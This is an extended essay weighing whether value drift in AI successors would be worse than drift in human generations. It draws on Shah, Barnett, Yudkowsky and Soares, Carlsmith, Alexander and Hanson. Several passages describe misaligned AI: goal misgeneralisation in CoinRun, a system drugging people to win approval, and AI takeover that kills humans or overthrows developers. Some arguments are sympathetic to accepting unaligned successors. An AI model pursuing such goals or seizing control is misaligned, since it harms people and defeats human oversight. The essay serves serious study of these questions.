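Shah offered Barnett a toy model in which a million different sets of values are compatible with humanity's broad moral concepts. Humans hold a random sample of a thousand of these sets, which we know includes Shah's. An aligned AI system weights every set in the human sample equally, so Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned system draws a new random sample of *S* sets from the million. Shah's values have an *S*/1,000,000 chance of being in that sample and get a weight of 1/*S* if they are, so their expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever *S* is. By Shah's values, the aligned system is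 therefore a thousand times better in expectation. A utilitarian can substitute utilitarianism for Shah's values and get the same answer.

This arithmetic also applies to humans. Barnett asked whether Shah would say the same about ordinary human generations, since we don't know what the next one will value either. Shah could answer that the next generation will still be human, but Barnett thought this would imply that moral values are innate, a bold claim with little evidence. Shah could also appeal to the long record of human generations. Barnett anticipated this and argued that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, which suggests that it is fragile in humans too. He conceded that values drift more slowly between human generations than they would with AI, but he thought that perhaps Shah should worry about ordinary drift almost as much.

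Shah agreed that human drift could be terrible. It would seem very bad to him if a future generation saw glory only in war, believed it had a duty to enslave its enemies and controlled the reachable universe. But he expected his values to correlate more closely with those of future humans than with those of unaligned AI, because he shares much more background with future humans. This could be true even if values aren't innate, since some values may help many kinds of human cultures survive without helping AI cultures. He also expected people to set values more deliberately in the near future, so he was less worried about generational drift, though still somewhat worried.

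A small change to the toy model shows where Shah and Barnett differ. In this version, a successor copies the human sample with probability *r* and otherwise draws a new one. The expected weight on Shah's values is then *r*/1,000 + (1 − *r*)/1,000,000. If *r* is 0.9, those values keep about nine-tenths of their weight. If *r* is 0.01, they keep about a ninetieth, which is still eleven times what a new draw would give them. Shah thinks *r* is considerably higher for future humans than for unaligned AI. Barnett's argument from pretraining implies that *r* is well above zero for AI too. Neither Shah nor Barnett estimated *r*.

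Barnett mainly replied that similarity to present humans is the wrong standard. He imagined people genetically engineering their children, people uploading themselves onto computers, and a conscious alien species arriving on Earth through a portal. Each would make the world's inhabitants less like Shah than ordinary future humans would be, but it is unclear that any would make the world worse by an impartial standard. If any change this large would destroy utilitarian values, we should not expect future humans to keep them either, so AI drift would not be much worse than other kinds.

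Shah was comfortable with the engineered children and the uploads because he thought their values would still correlate highly with his. The aliens worried him less than superintelligent AI but more than human-level unaligned AI, because people would have less control over the aliens than over human-level AI. So he did not think a broad concern for well-being was as fragile as his model had implied. He said he had assumed that fragility only because he took it to be Barnett's view.

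The reply succeeds against anyone who simply assumes that unfamiliar values are bad. But a utilitarian still has to care whether successors' values correlate with utilitarianism, because agents who are indifferent to well-being will produce it only by accident.

### Whether fear of drift favours people now alive

Barnett also argued that anyone who fears generational drift, because future people may hold much worse values, should adopt something close to near-termism and put people now alive first. This drift happens as people die and others are born, so one way to stop it is to keep the present generation alive with its preferences intact.

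Shah did not see why someone who wants their values to last should try to keep the present generation alive. He argued that many future people will share his values more closely than many present people do, so spreading those values would work far better. Nobody trying to build the effective altruism movement, he said, would think the best method was to stop the current generation from dying. Barnett answered that he had meant preserving the values of the whole generation, not those of one member. Shah agreed that keeping people alive makes sense for that purpose, but said that preserving a whole generation's values had never been his goal.

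So the conclusion holds only for someone who wants to preserve the current mixture of human values, including those they reject. Few people who worry about drift want that. Keeping people alive would also preserve the mixture only imperfectly, because people change their minds, and they would have more time to do so if they lived for several centuries.

### Empathy and felt pain

The dispute had by then narrowed to whether unaligned AI systems would be about as utilitarian as humans. Barnett argued that the modest level of utilitarianism among humans is probably not unusual, because creating many good experiences is a fairly simple aim that many kinds of minds might arrive at, much as separate civilisations might all think of building pyramids.

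Shah asked why any humans are utilitarians. If the explanation is only that the idea is simple to express in concepts that humans and AI systems share, he would agree with Barnett. But he thought a full explanation has to mention that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. If AI systems lack those features, they are less likely to become utilitarians.

Barnett replied that AI systems would probably feel pleasure and pain, for the reasons he had given about consciousness, and would have at least cognitive empathy, because working out what others are experiencing is useful. They might lack affective empathy, the tendency to share others' feelings. He doubted that this mattered much, because explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, whom he described as having reduced affective empathy.

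Shah did not accept the extrapolation. Nearly all humans have some affective empathy, so comparing people who have more with people who have less is weak evidence about minds that have none. This criticism is fair, and the evidence was only anecdotal. Shah also questioned whether AI systems would feel pain. Animals have to think and learn with the same brain, and pain plausibly helps them learn. In current AI training, a separate procedure does the learning and the model never receives its score as an input, so it has no opportunity to feel a bad score as painful. Octopuses and humans both evolved under the constraint of thinking and learning with one brain, so we may not learn much from their shared consciousness about minds that developed without that constraint. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at about 20 per cent and called the number made up.

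Barnett also suggested that AI systems might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the wish to leave nature alone. Shah answered that AI systems might equally lack the intuitions that support utilitarianism, and that a system with neither would not be utilitarian. Barnett denied that the two possibilities were symmetrical but did not explain why.

The exchange ended with a disagreement about the word "unaligned". Barnett used it for systems that companies train to be helpful and agreeable but that do not fully share anyone's preferences, just as employees do not fully share their employer's. Shah said he might well agree with Barnett about such systems, but he would describe that outcome as alignment having gone fairly well. The argument is therefore most persuasive for systems that people have shaped closely and that remain recognisably human in outlook. It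 is less reassuring about their successors many generations later.

### AI consciousness and who should be unmoved

For a utilitarian who values good experiences, the impartial argument fails if AI systems cannot be conscious. Human descendants with repugnant values could still enjoy their lives, but a future of unconscious machines would contain nothing of value. If almost any capable AI system is conscious, as Barnett suspects, both futures are full of minds that matter and his argument is at its strongest. If consciousness instead depends on features that designers could leave out, it matters a great deal whether those in control care about consciousness, and Greenblatt's and Shah's objections apply in full.

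Barnett considered someone who is certain that humans are conscious but thinks unaligned AI systems are only 70 per cent likely to be. For that person, the AI future is as good in expectation as the human one only if it would hold about 1.4 times as much well-being, assuming that its members are conscious. Barnett replied that it might hold more, since designers could fit more valuable experience into the same matter and energy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* likewise suggests that mass-produced digital minds could derive vast collective benefits from relatively few resources. This argument answers someone who is comparing AI systems with biological humans, but it is weaker against a future in which people stay in control and build digital minds themselves, because they could use the same efficient designs.

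Consciousness also makes suffering possible, and an impartial standard counts suffering too. A reader of Christiano's essay argued that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and that a powerful AI system might build workers that suffer if this was the most efficient way to direct them. A system indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a gentler method. Evidence that AI systems are conscious therefore makes the future they create matter more, but it does not show that this future would be good.

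Barnett notes that the argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious if we count satisfied preferences instead of experiences. But anyone who takes this view has to accept that an entity with no inner life can benefit from having its preferences satisfied. They also need a way to count preferences, since filling the universe with paperclips might satisfy only one preference.

Many people can accept every factual premise and remain unpersuaded. They include anyone who judges the future by present human preferences or thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake, as well as people like Greenblatt, who says he cares about what he would endorse on reflection, not about a simplified total utilitarianism. Barnett can call some of these views speciesist, but that charge has the same problem as Hanson's appeal to fairness, because the AI systems in question do not exist yet. *A Defense of the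 Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that AI systems with no morally relevant difference from humans would deserve similar moral consideration, and that their makers might owe them extra duties, like those of a parent. One can accept all of this and still prefer to create successors who share our values.

Even a committed total utilitarian has little reason to settle for whatever values AI systems happen to acquire. Greenblatt remarked that if Barnett is right that humans and unaligned AI would both leave enormous value unrealised, he should be excited about persuading humanity to give most of its resources to a carefully built successor with broadly reasonable moral views. Bentham's Bulldog has since proposed a similar handoff, in which people would first make sure that the AI systems were aligned, coherent and well tested. The systems would then weigh moral arguments and sometimes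 change their priorities.

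## The case that AI value drift is a greater loss

Barnett expects AI systems to absorb many human values from the text they learn from, even if nobody aligns them well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that inheriting many of our values is not enough. He claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever steers it has inherited human morality reliably and in detail, along with the higher standards by which people revise their morals. If he is right, successive generations of AI systems could keep most human values and still bring about a future with almost nothing we care about.

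### Losing one value out of many

Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had every human value but never got bored. It would work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third might value everything people value except conscious experience, so it would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether this last case was possible. He claimed that losing certain values would ruin the rest, but did not claim this of every value.

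He said he would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thought such a civilisation would exist only if someone valued it and worked to bring it about. People who are happy to leave the future unguided tend to picture strange and wonderful worlds, because their love of variety and discovery shapes what they imagine. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such love, and nothing will make it acquire one.

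Suppose the worth of a future depends on ten features, each scored from 0 to 1, and a successor achieves 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. If worth is the average of the scores, this future keeps 90 per cent of its possible value. If worth is the product of the scores, the future is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples work only where values multiply in this way. Consciousness plausibly does, at least for people who think that nothing matters unless someone experiences it, but it is less clear that boredom does. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith writes that he is no fan of experience machines but would still give up a lot to get a universe of bliss rather than one of paperclips. Some of his friends endorse repeating the best experience, or living in an experience machine.

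Leaving out a value completely is also an unusual mistake. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, said one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Yudkowsky has made a claim that covers smaller errors too. He wrote that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI system produced by following it would fall rapidly.

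Carlsmith's closest thing to a formal argument for the broader claim is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone aims at it. Suppose an agent's values are close to ours, so that it mostly shares our preferences among familiar options. A very powerful agent chooses from a far larger set of options. If its ranking and ours no longer agree across that larger set, its favourite option is no better for us than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless. Carlsmith doesn't consider this airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the rankings stop agreeing. The argument also depends on the agent pursuing its values as far as it can, since a machine that stopped after making a thousand paperclips would leave room for everything else.

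Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that any successful mind would develop boredom because boredom is useful. He thought most minds would develop only as much curiosity as was useful. They would explore for a while, find a good option and repeat it, whereas humans want novelty for its own sake. One reader objected that boredom is not special because coast guards and fruit flies use the same search pattern, which is mathematically optimal. This shows that capable agents will search well, but not that they will want to keep searching once they have found what they were looking for.

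In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He called making such a list a fool's errand, because human nature is so complicated, but added that if an alien species evolved just these few things, "we might even want to be friends". By that standard, a wider range of successors seems acceptable than if they had to inherit our values in detail. A successor with these traits might be good company even if it shared few of our particular aims.

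### Why training might miss

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give reasons in their 2025 book to expect large errors. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they start by noting that developers grow an AI system's motives instead of designing them, as a gardener supplies water and sunlight without knowing how a plant works. Training selects behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour while a system has little power. For example, evolution selected people who enjoyed sugar, and once they had the means, they invented sucralose. A system rewarded for winning people's approval might, with more power, drug them to make them express happiness. Or it might want something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from food.

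*IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI system on a video game called CoinRun. They rewarded it for collecting a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system still ran to the end and rarely collected it. During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned exactly the same reward, so nothing pushed the system towards the intended goal rather than the other.

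The experiment shows that this kind of error is real, but it is weaker evidence of how often the error would persist despite careful work. Developers could remove the ambiguity by putting the coin in many places during training. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such fixes are enough, because good behaviour in training is a poor guide to what a system will do once it is smarter and can reshape the world.

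They also reject the hope that a nearly right system would produce a nearly good future. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, distinguishes having all human values at a low weight from having only some of them. A system with all our values at a low weight might satisfy its other wants first and then put some resources towards ours, but one with a distorted version of our values would never pursue the real ones. They illustrate this, without forecasting it, with a system that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

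Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers who could build a superintelligence lacking only the love of novelty could almost surely add that too, so they do not think anyone will build such a system. They expect training to produce values far from the intended ones, rather than the near misses that made the 2009 essay vivid. Their case therefore depends less on how fragile value is than on how badly training works.

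Critics have attacked that part of the case. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that the book supports its central claim, that a mature AI system's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", with only a few vague examples. Another critic disputes the comparison with evolution, arguing that natural selection gave people brains that learn rather than a direct taste for ice cream, and that people like ice cream because they ate some and found it rewarding. If training an AI system resembles that kind of learning more than it resembles natural selection, it seems less likely to produce values far from the intended ones.

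Training on human writing might also narrow the error, as Barnett argued. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it helps, but not by much. They argue that a million monkeys at typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, than Shakespeare's complete works, but will still fail. This comparison assumes that training is close to random typing. Their critics deny that, and Grace's example of generated faces suggests the critics are right. But a program can draw a convincing face without caring about faces, so the example is better evidence that AI systems can learn our values than that they will adopt them. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book's thesis remains unproven, partly because the book does not settle how hard alignment is.

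### Why human drift might cost less

This reasoning still faces Hanson's objection that it proves too much, because if small differences in values ruin the future, we should worry about human descendants as well. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that human descendants start from a much better position. They write that people fail to notice how many ways an innocent-sounding wish can go wrong because they usually deal with other humans, who share "an enormous reef of values" with them.

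A reader of Grace's post about her conversation with Hanson gave examples of what humans share: a child's laughter, music, dance, stories, spring sunshine on the skin, a good meal. The reader thought that histories focused on conflict and cultural difference overlook this common core. Mowshowitz told Hanson something similar. In Lantz's paraphrase, he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BCE, even though he doesn't share them. He attributed this to specific features of biological humans.

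Hanson compares training AI systems to raising children. He told Grace that adults put children in situations that press them to act as if they shared adult values, and that eventually the children do share them. He asked why the result should differ for AI. The reader who listed the shared pleasures replied that raising a child works only because the brain's structure and the rules by which it grows limit what the child can learn from any upbringing. A machine with the same limits that grew up in a robot body might turn out equally well, but this reader regarded current language models as alien imitators that form no attachments and could abruptly become the opposite of what they seemed.

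Someone else in the discussion replied that the main question is whether developers can instil similar values in AI systems by any method, not how those systems compare with children, and that imitation seems to be working so far. This is a better way to frame the question, because the structure of a child's brain may explain why upbringing works on children, but that doesn't rule out other ways of instilling values.

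Carlsmith takes the point about human differences further than Hanson does. The Goodhart argument doesn't say how large a difference in values must be to matter, so it seems to apply between one human and another. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care about preventing suffering, though the two groups have similar bodies and brains and often read the same blogs. Given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about the exact definition of pleasure and regard one another's ideal universes as almost worthless. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared moral systems to train lines that share stations for most of the journey and then run to opposite ends of the map.

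Taken to its logical conclusion, this reasoning would mean that nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changed them slightly. Carlsmith does not believe that, and says that Yudkowsky does not either. One way to avoid the conclusion is to suppose that humans would come to similar values if they reflected enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would.

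Anyone who argues from how much humans share must also say how much sharing is needed. If Mowshowitz is right to be comfortable with the values of ancient China, a civilisation can differ considerably from ours and still be worth having, and we should be equally tolerant of AI systems that differ from us by the same amount. The case for a greater loss then depends on showing that AI values would move further from ours, or would lose something that human values keep through every change.

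### What a successor would need to keep

*Should The Future Be Human?* (Alexander, 2024) begins with a quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander imagines one future that would put him on Page's side and another that would put him on Musk's. In the optimistic one, AI systems live peacefully alongside people for a while, then settle the galaxy together with cyborgs, while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. The settlers remember humans fondly, argue about politics, put up monuments and make art that we could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It does only the science that making paperclips requires, and it destroys the records of human history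 to use their atoms.

Alexander expects something in between, and asks which features would make the difference. He puts consciousness first, because losing it might be a total loss. He hopes it comes with any sufficiently capable information processing, but notes that in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and current AI systems have nothing like them. Hanson suggested to Grace that the market might preserve consciousness, because customers who cared about it would pay at least 5 per cent more for AI assistants that had it. Grace suspected that people might prefer assistants that felt nothing. Customers also could not check whether an assistant was conscious, so Hanson's suggestion works only if the easiest way to make a machine seem conscious is to make it conscious.

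Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a language model already run at once, but working together they might resemble a hive mind more than a nation. Curiosity would partly survive, because even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would need to understand physics. Music and art are less likely to survive, since music seems to be a by-product of how human brains work. Much art may come from a wish to impress others, which AI systems with a different sense of individuality might not have. He also doesn't expect people to preserve these traits by merging with machines. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone. Now the human adds nothing, and Alexander expects any similar period for AI in general to end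 before merging becomes possible.

His list allows a great deal of drift. The settlers in his optimistic story have different hopes from ours, though we could still recognise them as hopes, and they discuss questions that are beyond us. He considers that future basically fine. Yudkowsky and Soares also want change. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that locking civilisation into the values of twenty-first-century humans would be "outright dystopian", and that humanity should build superintelligence one day. They object to handing control to a mind with no interest in other minds, because it would use up the resources any other kind of civilisation would need.

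The pessimistic story does not depend on an AI system having a goal as simple as making paperclips. In a parable by Soares, a system with complex values fills galaxies with puppet shows in which the puppets never say the same thing twice. Nobody is watching, because the system never had feelings and has since taken itself apart. Hanson considers the pessimistic story a cartoon, because he cannot imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour a paperclip maximiser. Competition might well rule out such a system, but it would preserve conscious beings only if consciousness helped a system to compete.

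### Replacement by death and by force

Even if successors had every trait on his list, Alexander would still object to their killing people. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet coming to exterminate humanity and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humanity to defeat them. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property settle both cases. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI systems that did not want to replace us by force.

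This objection would apply equally to invaders who shared our values, so it has nothing to do with drift. Most human heirs did not kill the people they replaced, and we do call it a catastrophe when one people replaces another by killing it. The fragility argument is entirely about drift, and would apply to an empty future even if the last humans had died peacefully.

Drift can still make violence more likely. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if powerful systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The book compares this to the fate of orangutans, whose forests people clear without any ill will toward them. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares had explained that horses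 outlived their economic use because some people like them. AI systems might spare us for the same reason, but developers would first have to make them care about us, and he thinks nobody knows how.

One critic replied that humans, our only example of highly intelligent minds, care at least a little about all sorts of things, so it would be surprising if AI systems cared a million times less. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that preferences affect one another. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI system that liked having humans around might edit them to suit its taste. This answer gives less reason to expect a good outcome for humans, but it also weakens the prediction that everyone would die.

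Carlsmith suspects that the problem has as much to do with power as with values. People who disagree deeply can live together because laws, incentives and rival powers stop any of them from imposing their ideal world on others. A commenter on his essay adds that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be a disaster too. But Carlsmith cautions that these protections work only while people keep some power. If agents who are indifferent to human welfare hold nearly all of it, competition among them does not help much.

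In an online exchange about AI risk, one participant argued that solving alignment for the first AI systems smarter than humans would not keep values fixed in later generations, so human values might be lost anyway. A critic compared this to telling Alice, a ten-year-old about to be hit by a car, that her life isn't really at stake because in twenty years she will have different values and a different career. The first participant replied that AI misalignment is itself a case of value drift, so the comparison was between two similarly bad things, not between death and growing up. The critic still thought that people who want new things because they have grown richer are quite different from an alien mind that developers grow to maximise numbers such as stock prices, and that then overthrows them.

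Somebody then changed the story so that Bob tells Alice she might get cancer or choke on an olive later. The first participant suggested making Alice ninety, because dying painlessly in an accident is not extremely bad for someone who would probably die within a few years anyway. Humanity's values are like a ninety-year-old if they would soon drift even after the first AI systems were aligned, and like a ten-year-old if something could stop that drift. The first participant thought that variation and selection would keep changing the world's inhabitants, as they did before humans existed, and that a global regime strict enough to prevent this might be worse than the drift. A sceptic replied that aligned AI systems with most of the computing power and military strength could step in when values strayed too far, and could not see how drift would continue "against the will of one or more nearby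 gpu clusters".

If the sceptic is right, aligning the first systems could save most of the future's value, and losing that value through misalignment would be like the death of a ten-year-old. If the sceptic is wrong, misalignment mainly brings forward a loss that was coming anyway, like the death of the ninety-year-old Alice. But this second comparison applies only to humanity's values. Most of the people whom an AI takeover would kill are not close to death, and nothing their distant descendants come to believe would shorten their lives.

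## The case that unguided drift is a loss in humans too

In his 2024 essay on Hanson, Carlsmith supposes, for the sake of argument, that Hanson is right about the facts, and that even without AI, future people's values would drift until the world they made was worthless from our point of view. He considers the response that we should then worry more about humans rather than less about AI, since anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over human values and no reason to exert less over the values of AI systems.

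This argument accepts most of the parity argument but denies its third step, that we accept such drift in our descendants. Carlsmith adds that people who controlled where values go would want to leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection, rather than fix today's opinions in place. He also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers would be by present values if they thought them over. He therefore concludes that if human drift is as bad as AI drift, we should try to guide both.

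### Why the survivors' approval proves little

People who are relaxed about past value change usually think it turned out well. But if Carlsmith is right that almost anyone is glad of their own values, later people would tend to approve of the change whether or not it was good.

Being glad of one's values after they change is weak evidence that the change was good. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of people are glad of their values after a good change and 90 per cent after a bad one. Learning that someone is glad then multiplies the odds that the change was good by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Regret is more informative because it is rarer. On the same numbers, 5 per cent regret a good change and 10 per cent a bad one, so learning that someone regrets a change halves the odds that it was good.

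History written by the survivors has a similar bias. Imagine a hundred generations whose values each move one step in a random direction. The typical distance covered grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the last generation would typically find the values of 100 generations ago about 10 steps from their own, those of 64 generations ago about 8, and those of 16 generations ago about 4. Their ancestors would seem to them to have come steadily closer to the truth, although nothing had guided the changes. Over the next hundred generations, values would typically move another 10 steps away from theirs.

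Listing only the groups that morality has come to include can also mislead, because it leaves out the duties people have abandoned. Many societies recognised duties to dead ancestors, gods and sacred places that few people in rich countries now feel. Perhaps these duties were mistakes and dropping them was progress too, but someone who counts only the additions assumes this without arguing for it.

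### Asking Aristotle

As a better first-pass test, Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they did not make our values more Greek. On the traditional view, Aristotle would have endorsed abolishing slavery on reflection, so preventing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

The test gives a fairly clear result for the practice of slavery. If Heath is right that Aristotle's defence rested on false psychology, correcting that psychology would have left Aristotle no justification for enslaving anyone. He might still have rejected Heath's further view that slavery would be wrong even if natural slaves existed. To accept that, he would have needed a moral argument as well, and nobody knows whether it would have persuaded him.

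The test may also give different results for different changes in values, since Aristotle might approve of one and reject another. In *Politics* he condemned lending at interest as the most unnatural way to make money, because he thought money was meant for exchange, not for producing more money. He might accept everything a modern economist told him about what interest does and still think that a society organised around acquiring wealth had mistaken the means of living for the point of it.

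For some changes, asking whether Aristotle would approve may have no answer. In a companion essay, *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith argues that people's values are partly unformed, like clay, and that people shape themselves as they think, argue and fall in love. If that is true of Aristotle, his conclusions could depend on which arguments he heard first, and there might be no fact about what he "really" wanted that settles whether he would approve.

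The test is awkward for Hanson, who denies that reason did much to change values in the past. As Carlsmith reads him, Hanson holds both that the Greeks would be horrified by our values even on reflection and that we should follow the Greeks' example in how much we control our descendants. This amounts to advising us to accept a future that would horrify us even if we fully understood it. If careful reflection reveals what is really good, we would be right to be horrified.

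If reason did drive the changes, and the Greeks would have come to agree with them, history is more reassuring, but only about changes that people would endorse, which aren't drift as defined here. Either way, the human record gives little support for accepting drift.

Hanson could reply that the cause of a change in values doesn't determine its merits. Status-seeking, trade or war might have changed people's values in ways their ancestors would still have approved of on reflection. Carlsmith's criticism holds only if the Greeks would have remained horrified, and Hanson's account of the causes doesn't by itself establish that. But Hanson would still need a reason to expect future changes to meet the same standard. A process that isn't directed at what people would endorse has no obvious tendency to produce it, in humans or in AI systems.

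Our ancestors' failure to control us doesn't show that they chose restraint. Carlsmith remarks that nobody knows how hard the Greeks tried to shape the future, or exactly how far they succeeded. Plato planned to raise children communally, under state direction, to produce the right kind of citizen. Earlier generations mostly lacked the means to carry out such plans, so we can't infer from their example what they would have done with better means.

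### Progress and luck

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that some moral change has been real improvement. They focus mainly on inclusion, the extension of moral concern to people outside one's own group. In their account, people become more exclusive when they see strong signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as disease, scarcity and violence, but evolution did not make them irredeemably tribal. Where life is safer, people can examine the rules they live by and revise them. Progress can reverse, and propagandists encourage this by presenting outsiders as a threat.

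If they are right, the first step of the parity argument is too strong, because reflection did contribute to some of the most important changes. Their theory also suggests that people can guide their descendants without choosing opinions for them, by keeping one another safe and prosperous so that the next generation finds it easier to think. The theory is less reassuring about AI systems, because it describes a mechanism of human psychology, and a successor without that psychology might not respond to safety in the same way.

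In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that history could easily have gone differently and that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and plantations were still profitable when Britain turned against the slave trade. The campaign depended heavily on a small number of people, many of them Quakers. Without them, he thinks, legal slavery might have lasted much longer, perhaps to the present.

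This could help the parity argument a little, because AI successors can't divert human values from a reliable course if those values never followed one. But it gives us no reason to worry less about drift in either humans or AIs. Suppose that a good future needs five moral reforms, and that each independently has an even chance of happening if left alone. The chance of getting all five is 1 in 32. Someone who believed this would want to improve the odds, as the abolitionists did.

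A value change can be both progress and contingent. It is progress, in the sense relevant here, if people would endorse it on reflection, and contingent if it might not have happened. Abolition may well have been both. Safer conditions could have made people receptive to the abolitionists' arguments, even if it was luck that anybody made those arguments effectively. The parity argument works only if past value change was both unreflective and acceptable. Buchanan and Powell cast doubt on whether the changes people are proudest of were unreflective, and MacAskill makes it harder to assume that past change was generally acceptable.

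### What unreflective drift forgoes

A future can be better than the present and still be a great loss compared with what was possible. Suppose we scored futures by what people now alive would endorse on reflection, and keeping today's values forever scored 40, unguided drift scored 50 on average, and careful reflection over a long period scored 90. Drift would then be 10 points better than keeping today's values, but 40 points worse than reflection.

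This loss is the same in kind whether the successors whose values drift are human or AI. It doesn't depend on their values being monstrous, or on value being so fragile that small changes ruin it. If a civilisation gradually lost interest in some good that its members would have come to treasure with more thought, it would suffer this loss without anyone noticing. People who find the paperclip stories far-fetched can therefore accept the argument, though it gives them no special reason to fear AI.

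This argument assumes that reflection has value and that attempts to guide values would promote it, but those attempts might fail badly. Using the scores above, suppose that guidance succeeds with probability *p* and freezes today's values if it fails. Guidance is then better than drift if 90*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 50, which requires *p* > 0.2. If failure instead produces a tyranny worth nothing, guidance is better only if 90*p* > 50, so *p* must exceed about 0.56. How bad failure would be can therefore matter as much as how likely it is. Too much guidance risks lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed.

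### Hanson's alarm about human culture

Since 2024, Hanson himself has warned that drift in human values is a disaster in progress. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he writes that rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". Carlsmith had used the same claim against him a few months earlier, and Hanson now gives it as a reason for worry. He thinks that cultural evolution drives the changes and has stopped working properly.

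In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson explains how cultural evolution can fail by comparing culture to a car. A driver stays on the road only if the speed, the bends, the steering and the driver's reaction time all stay within certain limits. Cultural evolution likewise needs enough variety among cultures, and strong enough selection between them, to keep up with changes in the environment and within each culture. Otherwise cultures drift away from behaviour that helps them survive and become what Hanson calls maladaptive.

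He thinks conditions were good three hundred years ago. Population doubled roughly once every thousand years, so circumstances changed slowly. Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures were reluctant to change and exposed to war, famine and pandemics. If one drifted into bad habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and their elites into a single world culture. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. Because of peace, health and wealth, cultures rarely die, and differences in birth rates are the main selection pressure left.

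In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson limits the worry to features such as norms and status markers, which are hard to vary among people who associate with each other, and exempts songs and technology. Nobody can privately try out a new rule about which lives deserve admiration, the way a firm can try a new machine and drop it if it fails. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of one of his talks, he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. He thinks the same holds for cultures, so rapid change inside one dominant culture doesn't reassure him.

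Falling fertility is the symptom he is most confident about. *Our Big Oops* adds mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine as plausible but less certain examples. He suggests that some of the drift is a random walk and some is a return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less war, work and religion. If the trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop.

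Hanson expects small, insular and fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who have been doubling every twenty years, to take over within a few centuries. Doubling at that rate for three hundred years would multiply a population by about 33,000. The new majority might then grow rich, form its own world culture full of activists, and go wrong in the same way. The podcast The Trajectory summarises Hanson as expecting the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive successor to replace it.

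This at first seems to conflict with his calm about AI descendants. His February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias contains both views. He forecasts that AI systems will win their conflicts with us, then warns that human culture has been drifting into maladaptation and says that competition from cheap AI labour could make it adaptive again sooner.

The two views are consistent if Hanson's standard is adaptiveness. He objects to change that selection no longer checks, not to descendants who want different things, and he expects selection to check AI systems. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* argues that capitalism could drive the evolution of AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift, unless people shielded AI systems from competition out of love or forced them to stay aligned with human culture out of fear. Many people propose such alignment to prevent AI drift, but in Hanson's view it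 would block a cure for human drift.

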